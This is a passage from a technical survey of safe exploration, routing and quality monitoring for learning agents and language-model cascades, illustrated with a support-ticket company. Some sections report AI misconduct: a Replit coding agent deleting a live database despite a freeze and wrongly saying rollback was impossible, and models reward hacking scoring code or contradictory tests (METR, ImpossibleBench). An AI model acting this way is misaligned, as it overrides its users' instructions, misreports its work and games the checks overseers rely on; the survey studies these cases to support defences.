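Fiedler and colleagues prefer to remove $B$ from the safety rule altogether. Their LoSBO algorithm still uses a Gaussian process to decide which trial would be most useful, but it decides what is safe from the measurement itself. If a measurement $y$ at setting $x$ can be wrong by at most $E$, then $x'$ is safe when

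$$y - E - L\,|x-x'| \ge h.$$

A poor statistical model can now slow the search but not make it unsafe. In the tests, LoSBO also ended with better settings, achieving 91% of the possible improvement over the threshold, compared with 82% for SafeOpt with the correct $B$. There is no proof that LoSBO always explores well.

LoSBO suits a thermometer with a known tolerance better than a ticket queue. A single resolved ticket gives $y=1$ whether the true resolution rate is 30% or 90%, and even a large batch can have a lucky result. The ticket company can make a large error unlikely, but it can't guarantee a limit on the error that is small enough to be useful.

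Both algorithms still need $L$. Fiedler and colleagues consider it a more reasonable requirement than $B$, because engineers can often say how quickly a quantity can change. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* argues that $L$ is about as hard to estimate as $B$. Estimating $L$ from trials is also circular, because the algorithms already need $L$ to keep those trials safe.

If the company assumes that lowering the effort dial by one notch can reduce the resolution rate by five points, the agent can't leave setting 10, because the worst case at setting 9 is 74.5%, which is below the minimum. If the company instead assumes one point, the lower bound of 77% at setting 6 allows the agent to try setting 5. But if the model stops checking the order history below setting 6 and resolves only 60% of tickets, the algorithm can't detect the mistake before the first bad answers. The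 company would be wise to test every setting on old tickets before it chooses $L$, since a drop that large should show up there.

### Keeping a way back

SafeOpt assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next, which is false in multi-step problems. For these, Moldovan and Abbeel state their requirement that the agent stay able to return as a probability. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in situation $S_T$. An exploring policy is safe at level $p$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

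$$\Pr\big[\pi_r \text{ brings the agent from } S_T \text{ back to its starting point}\big] \ge p.$$

The probability accounts for both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. For a robot helicopter, it is the chance of landing safely no matter when the experiment ends.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why some simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe actions is not enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent repeats an action. For instance, locking a customer's account once may be harmless, while a third lock closes it permanently.

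An agent also needs to know how to undo a mistake, not just that it can be undone. Suppose one of two backups contains a deleted record, and restoring the wrong one overwrites the other. The record is recoverable, but an agent that doesn't know which backup to use has only a 50% chance of recovering it.

Averaging over the possibilities can also be misleading. Suppose an undo command either always works or never works, and the agent considers both equally likely. In an averaged model, each attempt independently succeeds half the time, so the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%. The real probability stays at 50% however often the agent tries.

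Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check. They start from the averaged model and subtract a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain. Their algorithm computes the best policy for returning in this model, then looks for the most informative exploring policy that keeps the chance of return above $p$. The stricter condition may reject some safe policies, but those it accepts meet the required level if the agent's beliefs are correctly specified.

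Their simulated Mars rover had an area of two kilometres by one to explore. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. Without a safety rule, it soon got stuck in one, and over 15,000 steps it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units of entropy. When the rule required a 98% chance of being able to return ($p=0.98$), the reduction was 7,680 units. At $p=0.70$, it was 35,975 units, but the rule then tolerated a 30% chance of no return. When the researchers applied the 98% rule to the averaged model alone, the rover did as badly as with no rule.

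Caution increased learning in this test because a stuck rover stops learning. A company that wipes a customer's account can keep exploring with the next customer, so it has less natural incentive to be careful. A 98% return probability would also be far too low for deletions.

Later work relaxes the requirement to return to the starting point. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020), the agent must instead be able to return to a set of situations already known to be safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) combines this idea with SafeOpt's smoothness rule. A new situation joins the safe set only if the rule certifies it, the agent can reach it in one step from the existing set, and a path through certified situations leads back.

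Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Processing a new measurement then takes the same time regardless of how many came before, whereas the computation for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. On Martian terrain data, where one-sixth of the cells were too steep, their algorithm explored in 0.79 seconds and never entered an unsafe cell. An earlier method took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe cell once.

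The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe cells for the new method and 674 for the old one. But it describes the map as a 40 by 40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells, so the first figure can't be a count of cells on that map. The speed comparison doesn't depend on that figure. The new method needs more measurements than the old one, a trade that suits a rover with a weak computer but not the ticket company, where each measurement involves a customer.

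Requiring a way back can also be too strict, because some actions that cannot be undone are harmless, such as sending a customer a correct answer. Yang and colleagues require only that the agent can always continue safely. They define a feasible zone as a set of situations and actions that meets two conditions. Every situation in the zone obeys the limits, and every outcome of those actions that the agent considers possible leads to another situation in the zone.

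The size of this zone depends on how much the agent knows. A vague model of the environment allows many possible outcomes, some of them dangerous, so the zone is small. Data from inside the zone narrow the possibilities, so the zone can grow and the agent can collect new data. Yang and colleagues prove that their method alternates between expanding the zone and improving the model until neither can change further. They also prove that this growth depends on some form of continuity. If the environment outside the zone could behave in any way, the agent could learn nothing about it from data collected inside.

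### Handing over to a trusted policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, turn trusted policy oversight, one of the six routes from 2016, into an algorithm called SOOPER. Before each action, it adds the harm so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the harm still to come if the agent takes the action and the trusted policy handles everything afterwards. Leaving out the discounting of later harm, the agent may proceed if

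$$\text{harm so far} + \text{forecast harm} < d,$$

where $d$ is the limit on expected harm in one episode. Otherwise the trusted policy takes over.

Suppose the company sets the limit at 0.05 per conversation, and a small mistake has already used up 0.01. The cheap model proposes asking for an order number, with a forecast of 0.02. The total would be 0.03, so it may ask. It then proposes changing the customer's email address, with a forecast of 0.06. The total would be 0.07, so the strong model takes over before the change.

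SOOPER also trains the agent in a learned simulation. Each simulated episode ends where the trusted policy would step in, and the agent receives the reward that policy would be expected to earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid handing over control when it can safely do better itself. At the ticket company, such an agent would learn to handle more conversations without the expensive model.

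Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the real dynamics differed from those used to train the trusted policy. Some came from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. SOOPER kept average harm within the limit throughout training on all five. The researchers then trained a remote-controlled race car, with 60 control decisions a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within the limit and ended with about twice the reward of the trusted policy.

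*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles uncertainty by sampling several possible versions of the environment. Its algorithm, SBSRL, accepts a policy only if the policy's expected harm stays below a tightened limit in every version. If a ticket policy were safe in nine versions but wiped accounts in the tenth, SBSRL would reject it. The algorithm also requires each new policy to collect a minimum amount of information, and it stops exploring when no safe policy can do so.

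In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every training episode. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks, which is the failure Moldovan and Abbeel had predicted. In three repetitions on a race car, SBSRL again stayed within the limit, while a version that relied on the average forecast caused more harm during training.

A shield, or safety filter, is a simpler form of takeover. It checks each action the agent proposes and replaces only the unsafe ones, and the agent then continues. Learned controllers for building cooling use similar filters. Yang and colleagues object that people usually write the rules for these filters and tend to make them too strict, which leaves the agent little room to learn.

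*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies an earlier safety filter that weakened all movement towards or away from a limit, so a robot near the limit had trouble getting away from it. The new version changes an action only if it would bring the robot closer to the limit. Magliano, Liu and colleagues argue that it is as safe as the earlier filter, provided that the model of the robot and the limits are both correct.

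A ticket shield could block every deletion but let the cheap model continue the conversation. This works for actions that are dangerous on their own. If the danger comes from a series of steps that each look harmless, the company needs a forecast like SOOPER's.

### What the guarantees depend on

Each of these methods needs something to start from. The table lists what the four main methods from 2026 need for their guarantees and how they performed in training.

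| Method | Safe start | Other requirements | What the limit covers | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendl and colleagues | A policy that is safe in every version of the environment considered possible | Known smoothness limits and a known $B$ | Expected harm per episode | None reported |
| Vignola and colleagues | At least one policy that is safe with a margin | A known $B$ and enough sampled versions | Expected harm per episode | None reported |
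| Yang and colleagues | A small feasible zone | No randomness, known continuity, and a model that includes the truth | Every step | None in simulated control tasks |
| Murali and colleagues | A few safe situations | Known effects of every action and a known $L$ | Every step, with high probability | None |

A limit on expected harm still allows disasters. If a wiped account counts as a harm of 1 and the limit is 0.05, the agent may wipe an account in one conversation out of twenty. The race car could likewise touch a tyre without breaking its limit. To allow only one wiped account in a million conversations, the company would have to set the limit at 0.000001 and would then need forecasts accurate enough to detect such a small risk.

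Caution about every version of the environment in the agent's model doesn't help if the real one is missing. Suppose that in every version the "close account" button only hides the account, but a software update has made it erase the data. The pessimistic forecast of harm would still be close to zero. The strong model, meant as the safe fallback, might press the same button.

The theory and the experiments also diverge. Wendl and colleagues prove their guarantee for a model with known error limits, but use a group of neural networks in practice and take their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues do the same on the race car. For their theoretical version, the number of sampled environments $M$ has to satisfy

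$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-k(B^2/2 + \phi)}\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of quantities that describe the situation, $\delta$ is the permitted chance that no sample is close enough to the truth, and $\phi$ grows with the precision required. With $B=1$, $\delta = 5\%$ and $k = 45$, the number of inputs in the race-car test, $M$ would be at least 18 billion even if $\phi$ were zero. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

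The experiments are therefore better evidence for the practical versions than the theorems are. The experimental results are encouraging, particularly because the simpler versions failed under the same conditions. But three or five repetitions with one small car are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. The two race-car studies also come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, so they aren't independent confirmation.

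### Language-model agents

Smoothness is a poor assumption for the actions of a language-model agent, though it may be reasonable for an effort dial. A command that deletes test records may differ by a single word from one that deletes live records. The harm from an open-ended conversation is also hard to forecast. The company can instead change the environment so that fewer actions are final. It can run an action in a sandbox (a closed copy of the system), stage the action to take effect later, or keep whatever is needed to reverse it.

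| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change a database | Run the change on a copy | Restore a backup |
| Edit a customer's record | Show the edit to a person | Restore the previous version |
| Delete an account | Hide it and erase it after 30 days | Unhide it within the 30 days |
| Pay a refund | Hold the payment for a day | Ask the customer to return the money |
| Send an email | Keep it as a draft for an hour | Send a correction |
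| Reveal another customer's data | Block access to the data | No remedy |

The reversibility classes proposed in *Can You Undo It?* could help the company decide which treatment each action needs. An action's class depends on the system around the agent as well as the action itself. For example, deletion is reversible for 30 days in this table only because someone built in that delay. A reversal can also be incomplete. If the company makes hourly backups and handles 10,000 tickets a day, restoring a backup could erase the changes from about 400 tickets.

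Such protections can fail. Fortune reported that in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a network for software businesses. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to make changes without approval. After the deletion, the agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

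The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. A shield that withheld write access to the live database would have stopped the command regardless of what the agent concluded. The recovery also shows why people should test how to restore data in advance rather than rely on what the agent says about it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have treated recoverable data as lost.

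*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents that repairs faults in cloud services. If a repair makes the service worse, the system undoes it before the agents try something else. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents. That comparison is between whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of undoing failed repairs. The approach also depends on detecting when a repair has made things worse, which is easier when a service crashes than when a customer receives a plausible but wrong answer.

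## How does the agent know that quality is above the floor?

Undoing a bad change helps only if someone notices it was bad. The quality reserve, the safe set and the handover to a trusted policy also depend on measuring the agent's work, and those measurements are noisy, slow and sometimes wrong.

*Model Routing & Escalation* describes how Bernstein, an open-source program, assigns coding tasks to language-model agents. Bernstein's code includes a rule called a capability floor. If a provider is unavailable and a task has to move to another provider's model, the new model's strength rating must match the task's complexity. A highly complex task can go only to a model rated high or very high. The ratings are fixed in advance, so the rule needs no measurement, but its reliability depends on their accuracy.

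Bernstein also uses a separate bandit algorithm, which explores on 10% of tasks and records how often each model succeeds in each role, such as backend programming. If the cheapest model has at least five results and a success rate below 0.80, Bernstein skips it and starts with the next one. Five results are too few to make this decision reliably. The table gives the chance that a model passes a single check made after either five or twenty tasks.

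| True success rate | Passes after 5 tasks | Passes after 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 5% |
| 77% | 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% |

A model with a 60% success rate passes the five-task check a third of the time, and a model with a 90% success rate fails it 8% of the time. A few more tasks will usually show that the 60% model is below the floor, but even twenty can barely distinguish a 77% success rate from 80%. A good model that fails the check through bad luck also gets fewer tasks afterwards, so the agent is slow to gather the evidence that would correct the mistake.

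### How many graded tickets it takes

Suppose the strong model resolves 80% of tickets, and the ticket company wants to notice if a cheaper option resolves only 77%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. With a one-sided test, the number of graded tickets for each option is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

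where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. For 0.80 and 0.77 this comes to about 2,300. Because the formula squares the gap, a fall of ten points needs only 230 tickets per option, and a fall of one point needs about 20,000. If the company already knows the strong model's rate from a long record, about 1,140 tickets for the cheap model are enough, provided that the tickets haven't become easier or harder since.

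At 10,000 tickets a day with 5% of them used for trials, the cheap model collects 2,300 results in about five days. Collecting that many for billing disputes, which arrive at 500 a day, would take three months. Checking a floor for each class of ticket is much slower than checking a floor on the average, and this also limits how small a stage of a release can usefully be.

A small test can also miss a real fall in quality. With 300 graded tickets per option, it would detect a three-point fall only 23% of the time. If the company treats "no significant difference" as approval, it will approve the worse model in the other 77% of cases. It should instead assume that the cheap model is below the floor and require evidence against that, so that a small sample leads to no approval rather than a wrong one.

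### Looking at the results more than once

The calculation above assumes that the company checks the results once, after all the tickets are in, but a learning agent checks after every ticket. Each additional check increases the probability of a false alarm. With ten equally spaced checks, an ordinary two-sided 5% test raises a false alarm about 19% of the time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) called ordinary results from website experiments "wholly unreliable" for anyone who makes decisions while watching them come in.

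More recent measurements show the same problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test raised false alarms far more often than the intended 5%, while a test designed for repeated looks stayed below 5%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a common way to monitor model quality, which is to repeat an ordinary test on a moving window after each new result. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

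A sequential test stays valid however often anyone looks. One way to build it is as a series of bets. Suppose the floor is 76% and a program starts with one imaginary dollar, which it bets against the claim that the cheap model resolves at most 76% of its tickets. After $t$ tickets its wealth is

$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i\,(x_i-0.76)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a resolved ticket and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. With a bet of 0.2, a resolved ticket multiplies the wealth by 1.048 and an unresolved one by 0.848. If the model is at or below the floor, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars to one in twenty. The program can therefore check after every ticket and approve the model as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

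If the true rate is 80%, this takes about 660 tickets on average. A model at 77% is also above the floor, but a bet of 0.2 is too large for such a narrow margin, and the wealth would almost certainly shrink in the long run. The program may change its bet size as it goes, provided it chooses each bet using only earlier results.

*Always Valid Inference* and its successors give the same protection to confidence intervals. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence, a range that contains the true score at every moment with the stated probability, so an evaluator can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough. At any given sample size, this range is wider than one planned for that size alone. The bounds in Conservative UCB and SafeOpt are already wider for the same reason, since they have to hold in every round.

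### Certifying a cascade

A cascade sends a request to a cheap model first and passes it to a stronger one if the answer looks doubtful, usually because its confidence score is below a threshold. Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, point out that no threshold corresponds to a known error rate, because language models are overconfident to a degree that varies with the subject. Conformal risk control therefore checks a threshold against labelled examples, without assuming that the confidence scores are accurate.

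Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, apply it to a cascade of three models. Their method, CompCRC, limits the probability that a random request gets a wrong answer that some stage accepted. Each request is accepted at most once, so this risk is the sum of the stages' contributions. For example, if a stage accepts 10 of 100 requests and gets two of those wrong, its error rate is 20% but its contribution is 2%. CompCRC works as follows:

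1. Divide the labelled data into separate sets for design, selection and certification.
2. On the design set, divide the total risk budget $\alpha$ among the stages in up to eight different ways, and find acceptance thresholds for each.
3. On the selection set, pick the candidate with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy, and change nothing afterwards.
4. Run this cascade on a fresh certification set of $n$ requests for each stage, and count the $m$ wrong answers that the stage accepts. The stage passes if

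$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is its share of the budget.

5. Use the cascade if every stage passes. Otherwise use a fallback chosen in advance.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the first stage had an error limit of 26.3% and accepted 81 wrong answers in 318 questions. Adding one to each count gives 82/319, or 25.7%, so the stage passed, but two more errors would have made it fail.

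The extra 1 in the fraction stands for the next live request, which the method counts as an error. If the stage passes, errors make up at most a share $\alpha_k$ of all $n+1$ requests, whether or not the live one is an error. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the live request could equally well have been any of the others, so its expected contribution to the risk is also at most $\alpha_k$.

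Sun and colleagues tested CompCRC with models of 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). With a risk budget of 0.45, all stages passed on all three test sets. Compared with a method that certifies only the total, CompCRC raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2 percentage points, and on HellaSwag it also cut cost by 30%. But each test set had only 300 questions, so the gains were four, two and six questions. A simpler option also did better. In the table, a cost of 1 is the cost of a router that uses confidence scores without certification.

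| Test | Certified cascade: accuracy | Cost | Middle model alone: accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

A certificate limits a cascade's errors, but it doesn't show that the cascade is worth building. On all three tests, sending every question to the middle model was cheaper and more accurate than using the cascade.

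The budget of 0.45 is also very loose, since it allows wrong answers to almost half of requests. Sun and colleagues chose it for the comparison because both methods passed at it. The smallest budgets at which CompCRC passed were 0.35, 0.30 and 0.40. A floor of 76% for the ticket company corresponds to a budget of 0.24, and no cascade passed at the nearest budgets tested, 0.20 and 0.25. The guarantee doesn't cover a company that tries several budgets and keeps one that passes.

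The guarantee also does not ensure that a particular certified cascade is within its budget. It holds on average over certification sets as well as requests, and a cascade that fails certification counts as zero error. A first stage with a true contribution of 30%, above the 26.3% allowed, would still pass about 6% of the time. The average also combines all kinds of request. Exchangeability, which the guarantee assumes, fails as soon as live tickets become harder than the labelled ones.

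The guarantee does not cover requests that every stage rejects. The cascade still returns its highest-confidence answer to them, but they count as zero error. This happened to only three of the 300 GSM8K questions, and the reported accuracy and risk imply that all three answers were wrong. The ticket company should send such requests to a person and count the results.

Dou and colleagues instead detect doubt by asking the cheap model the same question 16 times. Their cascade drops every answer that comes up too rarely, with a cut-off calibrated to keep the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and accepts an answer only if it is the only one left. With two models and $\alpha = 10\%$, the proven limit on accepted errors is 20%, because each stage can add up to 10%. In tests with Llama models, the cascade dropped the right answer for less than the target 10% of questions on six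 of eight benchmarks, and for 13% on the worst.

A three-stage version of this cascade reached 85.0% on the same 300 MMLU questions, compared with 83.3% for CompCRC, but it cost almost 18 times as much, partly because of the repeated sampling. The cascade also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a support ticket doesn't have.

*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a case closer to the ticket company's. Its router handled about 5,000 customer-service requests a day in an eight-week pilot and reduced model costs by 58%. The target was to accept substandard answers on at most 5% of requests, and the measured rate was 4.8%. In benchmark tests with requests from an unfamiliar domain, the rate rose to 8.1%. The paper recommends treating the conformal threshold as a starting point and monitoring the system afterwards.

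That advice is also sound because the threshold, as the paper describes it, is set using the uncertainty scores of answers that were good enough. It therefore limits how many good answers are sent to a stronger model unnecessarily, but not how many bad answers the router accepts. If a small model failed on 30% of requests and was equally confident when right and wrong, the router would accept about 95% of those failures. The method therefore does not guarantee the 4.8% measured in one pilot.

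### Who grades the answers?

All of these calculations treat the grades as correct. A program can grade code by running tests, but somebody has to read the answers to support tickets. At two minutes each, the 4,600 tickets needed to compare two options would take a person about 153 hours, so companies often use another language model to grade the answers.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists errors that earlier studies measured in LLM judges. A judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions, the order in which it sees the answers, and its own knowledge. Most evaluation systems nevertheless treat the verdicts as true or apply only rough corrections.

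Even random mistakes distort the result. Let $q_1$ be the share of good answers that the judge approves and $q_0$ the share of bad answers that it rejects. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. A model that resolves 80% of tickets would score 78% with this judge, and a model that resolves 70% would score 72%, so a gap of ten points shrinks to six. The company can reverse the distortion with

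$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1},$$

but it can't recover the lost information. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would take about 6,700 judged tickets per option instead of 2,300, even if the company knew the judge's error rates exactly.

In practice it has to estimate those rates from answers that people have graded. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes this uncertainty in a test that approves a model only if there is good evidence that its failure rate is below a limit. Suppose people grade 500 answers, of which 100 are failures, and the judge grades another 10,000. The table shows how high the measured success rate, corrected for the judge's errors, must be for the company to certify a floor of 76% with a 5% risk of error.

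| Evidence | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| The 500 human grades alone | 79.1% |
| A judge that catches 70% of failures and rejects 10% of good answers | 80.5% |
| A judge that catches 90% of failures and rejects 5% of good answers | 78.3% |

With the weaker judge, the company would do better to ignore the 10,000 extra grades. Over 90% of the uncertainty comes from the 500 human grades used to estimate the judge's error rates, so more judged tickets hardly help. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge is worth using. They also find that prediction-powered methods, which use the judge only to reduce the noise in human grades, have more statistical power than their own method, which shows more clearly how the judge errs.

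An automatic score can also hide harm to individual customers. Guo and colleagues' router kept about 96% of the strongest model's score on customer-service replies and financial summaries, but human experts found about 8% to 9% of its answers substantially worse than that model's. In the pilot, two senior agents checked 500 replies and rated 2.6% unacceptable, compared with 1.8% before. At 5,000 requests a day, that difference would mean 40 more unacceptable replies. But 13 unacceptable replies out of 500 are consistent with any rate from 1.5% to 4.4%, so the audit was too small to establish whether quality had fallen.

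### Results that arrive late or not at all

*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a program reports success or failure right after each call, as tests do for code, but a customer may take three days to reopen a support ticket that looked resolved. At 500 trials a day, the company would have started 1,500 trials before it had the first day's full results. If the cheap model resolved only 60% of those tickets, it would already be 240 short of a 76% floor.

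When results are delayed, the agent can stay safe by counting every pending trial as a failure until its result arrives. An agent that keeps a quality reserve then can't start more trials than the reserve could absorb if they all failed. A faster signal, such as a thank-you from the customer, shortens the wait but may be a poor guide to whether the problem is solved. Some failures are never reported. For example, a customer who gives up doesn't reopen the ticket, so the trial is recorded as a success.

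The agent also sees results only for the model it used, and its own choices can make those results misleading. Suppose 60% of tickets are easy and the true success rates are as follows.

| Model | Easy tickets | Hard tickets | All tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 65% | 80% |
| Cheap | 85% | 50% | 71% |

If the router sends easy tickets to the cheap model and hard ones to the strong model, the cheap model will average 85% and the strong model 65%, even though the cheap model is worse on both kinds of ticket. An agent that learned from these averages would start sending the hard tickets to the cheap model too.

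To prevent this, the company can assign a small share of each class of tickets to the models at random and compare the models only on those tickets. Some hard tickets then have to go to the cheap model, unless the company runs it in a shadow stage and pays for both answers. A log of the router's reasons can't replace this comparison. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Okamoto, Erol and Riedl, 2026) describes a router that explains its choices in a customer-support example, and notes that the explanations don't cover what the chosen model does after it is selected.

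### When quality changes after approval

A model that passes every test can later fall below the floor because the provider has updated it or the tickets have changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats detecting such a decline as a change-point detection problem. A program monitors a stream of scores and raises an alarm when their distribution seems to have shifted. A more sensitive program detects a decline sooner but raises more false alarms.

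A score may also fall because the judge has changed, since the judge is usually a model that its provider can update without notice. To detect this, Li uses a set of answers that people graded before monitoring began. The judge regrades a few of them at regular intervals. The answers and their human grades are fixed, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades shifts, the judge must have changed. If only the scores on new answers fall, the product or its traffic has changed.

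Li tried this with two real changes to a judge. The monitor detected the first, a version update, in all 60 runs and never mistook it for a change in the product. The second, a stricter set of instructions, lowered the product's scores, and the monitor correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The whole arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge grade every answer.

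In another of Li's experiments, quality fell on only one topic. When the decline was mild, a test on the overall average never detected it, but separate tests for each topic did. Anthropic's evaluations also missed a decline in its coding agent, Claude Code, that users had noticed.

Besides detecting a decline, the agent has to discard its old evidence. The router in *ParetoBandit* multiplies the weight of past results by 0.997 with each new request, so a result keeps 37% of its weight after 333 requests and 5% after 1,000. The router also becomes more likely to try models it hasn't used for a while, so it can detect when a bad model has improved.

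Forgetting old results limits how precisely the agent can estimate a model's quality. When each ticket is either resolved or not, the 0.997 rule gives a margin of error of about three percentage points at a success rate of 80%, even if every ticket goes to the same model. More traffic doesn't reduce this margin. A memory short enough to catch a sudden collapse within a few hundred tickets is too short to confirm that a model is within three points of the default. The company therefore needs a short memory to detect collapses and a longer record to approve models.

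*ParetoBandit* combines forgetting with a cost pacer, which holds average spending at or below a budget $B$. The pacer keeps a running average of recent cost, $\bar c_t$, and adjusts a penalty on expensive models after each request:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + 0.05\left(\frac{\bar c_t}{B}-1\right),$$

with $\lambda$ kept between 0 and 5. If spending runs 20% over budget, the penalty rises by 0.01 per request until the router chooses cheaper models. While the penalty is above zero, the router also excludes the most expensive models outright.

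The tests used 1,824 benchmark prompts and three models whose prices spanned a 530-fold range, and were repeated 20 times. Average cost never exceeded a binding budget by more than about 4%, even when prices changed midway. When a new model joined, the router gave it 20 compulsory trials and then rejected it if it was bad.

In the test closest to the ticket company's problem, one model's score fell by about 18% for 608 prompts while its price stayed the same. With a moderate budget, the router cut that model's share of requests from 71% to 50%. Spending stayed within the budget throughout. After the model recovered, the average score was 0.863, compared with 0.885 before the decline. A version without a budget kept its score at about 0.93 during the decline by spending 24% more.

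An agent with a capability floor would have to let cost rise to protect quality, as the second version did. *ParetoBandit* names the missing quality floor as a limitation and suggests reversing the pacer, so that the penalty responds to quality that is too low instead of spending that is too high. This would be harder than controlling spending, because the router learns the price of each call when the call ends but has to judge quality from grades that may be late, noisy or missing. All the tests replayed stored scores from a model judge, without such delays.

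### Agents that learn to pass the test

The errors described so far are accidental, but an agent that gains from a good score may also raise the score without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gave examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write a faster program, it found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned that answer. The model exploited the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks and in under 1% on another. METR suggested that the difference arose because the model could see the whole scoring code in the first set.

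Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured this more directly in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by changing the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could then pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set. Hiding the tests from the models reduced the pass rate to almost zero. Both studies concern coding models from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models or to support tickets. Models used as judges can also be manipulated. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that these judges' verdicts diverge from human verdicts under adversarial pressure.

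The same thing could happen in the ticket queue. If a ticket counts as resolved when the customer doesn't reopen it within three days, a reply that asks the customer to wait five working days will score well. Bernstein has a similar weakness. One of its checks passes a task to a stronger model if the end of the agent's output contains a phrase such as "I'm not sure", so an agent that never expresses doubt gets past it.

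A router can produce this effect even if none of its models learn. Suppose model A resolves 78% of tickets and model B 70%, but B's wrong answers sound more convincing. The judge approves 95% of good answers from either model, but rejects 70% of A's bad answers and only 40% of B's. It therefore approves about 81% of A's answers and almost 85% of B's. With a floor of 76%, the router would choose B, although B's true resolution rate is six points below the floor. More trials would only increase the router's confidence in the wrong choice. To correct the scores, the company has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model.

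People outside the company may also write requests designed to make a router choose an unsuitable model, so quality measured on ordinary traffic doesn't show how the system would perform under attack.

Independent grading removes some of these opportunities. The agent should not be able to access the scoring code or edit the records. People should grade a random sample of finished tickets, including ones that the agent closed and the customer never reopened. The company should not use these grades to train the agent or guide the router, because any score used to pick a model will in time favour models that are good at getting that score. If the judge's scores rise while the human grades stay level, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the judge.

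Such an audit is still only a sample. With 500 tickets, its margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, and it has a 61% chance of containing no example of a failure that happens once in 1,000 tickets. Human graders can also be fooled by a plausible wrong answer, and a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. An independent audit also can't correct a bad definition of quality. If the company counts a ticket as resolved once the customer stops writing, a grader who applies that rule will also approve an agent whose replies make customers give up.

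## What happened when live systems tried cheaper settings?

Nearly all the results so far come from proofs, simulations or replayed data, and few companies have published what happened when a live system tried a cheaper setting. Three cases have enough detail to compare: a controller for cooling buildings, a coding agent, and ChatGPT. Only the cooling controller was designed to explore. People made most of the changes in the other two cases, but they faced the same problem as a learning agent, because they couldn't be sure how much a saving would lower quality until users had tried it.

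### BCOOLER

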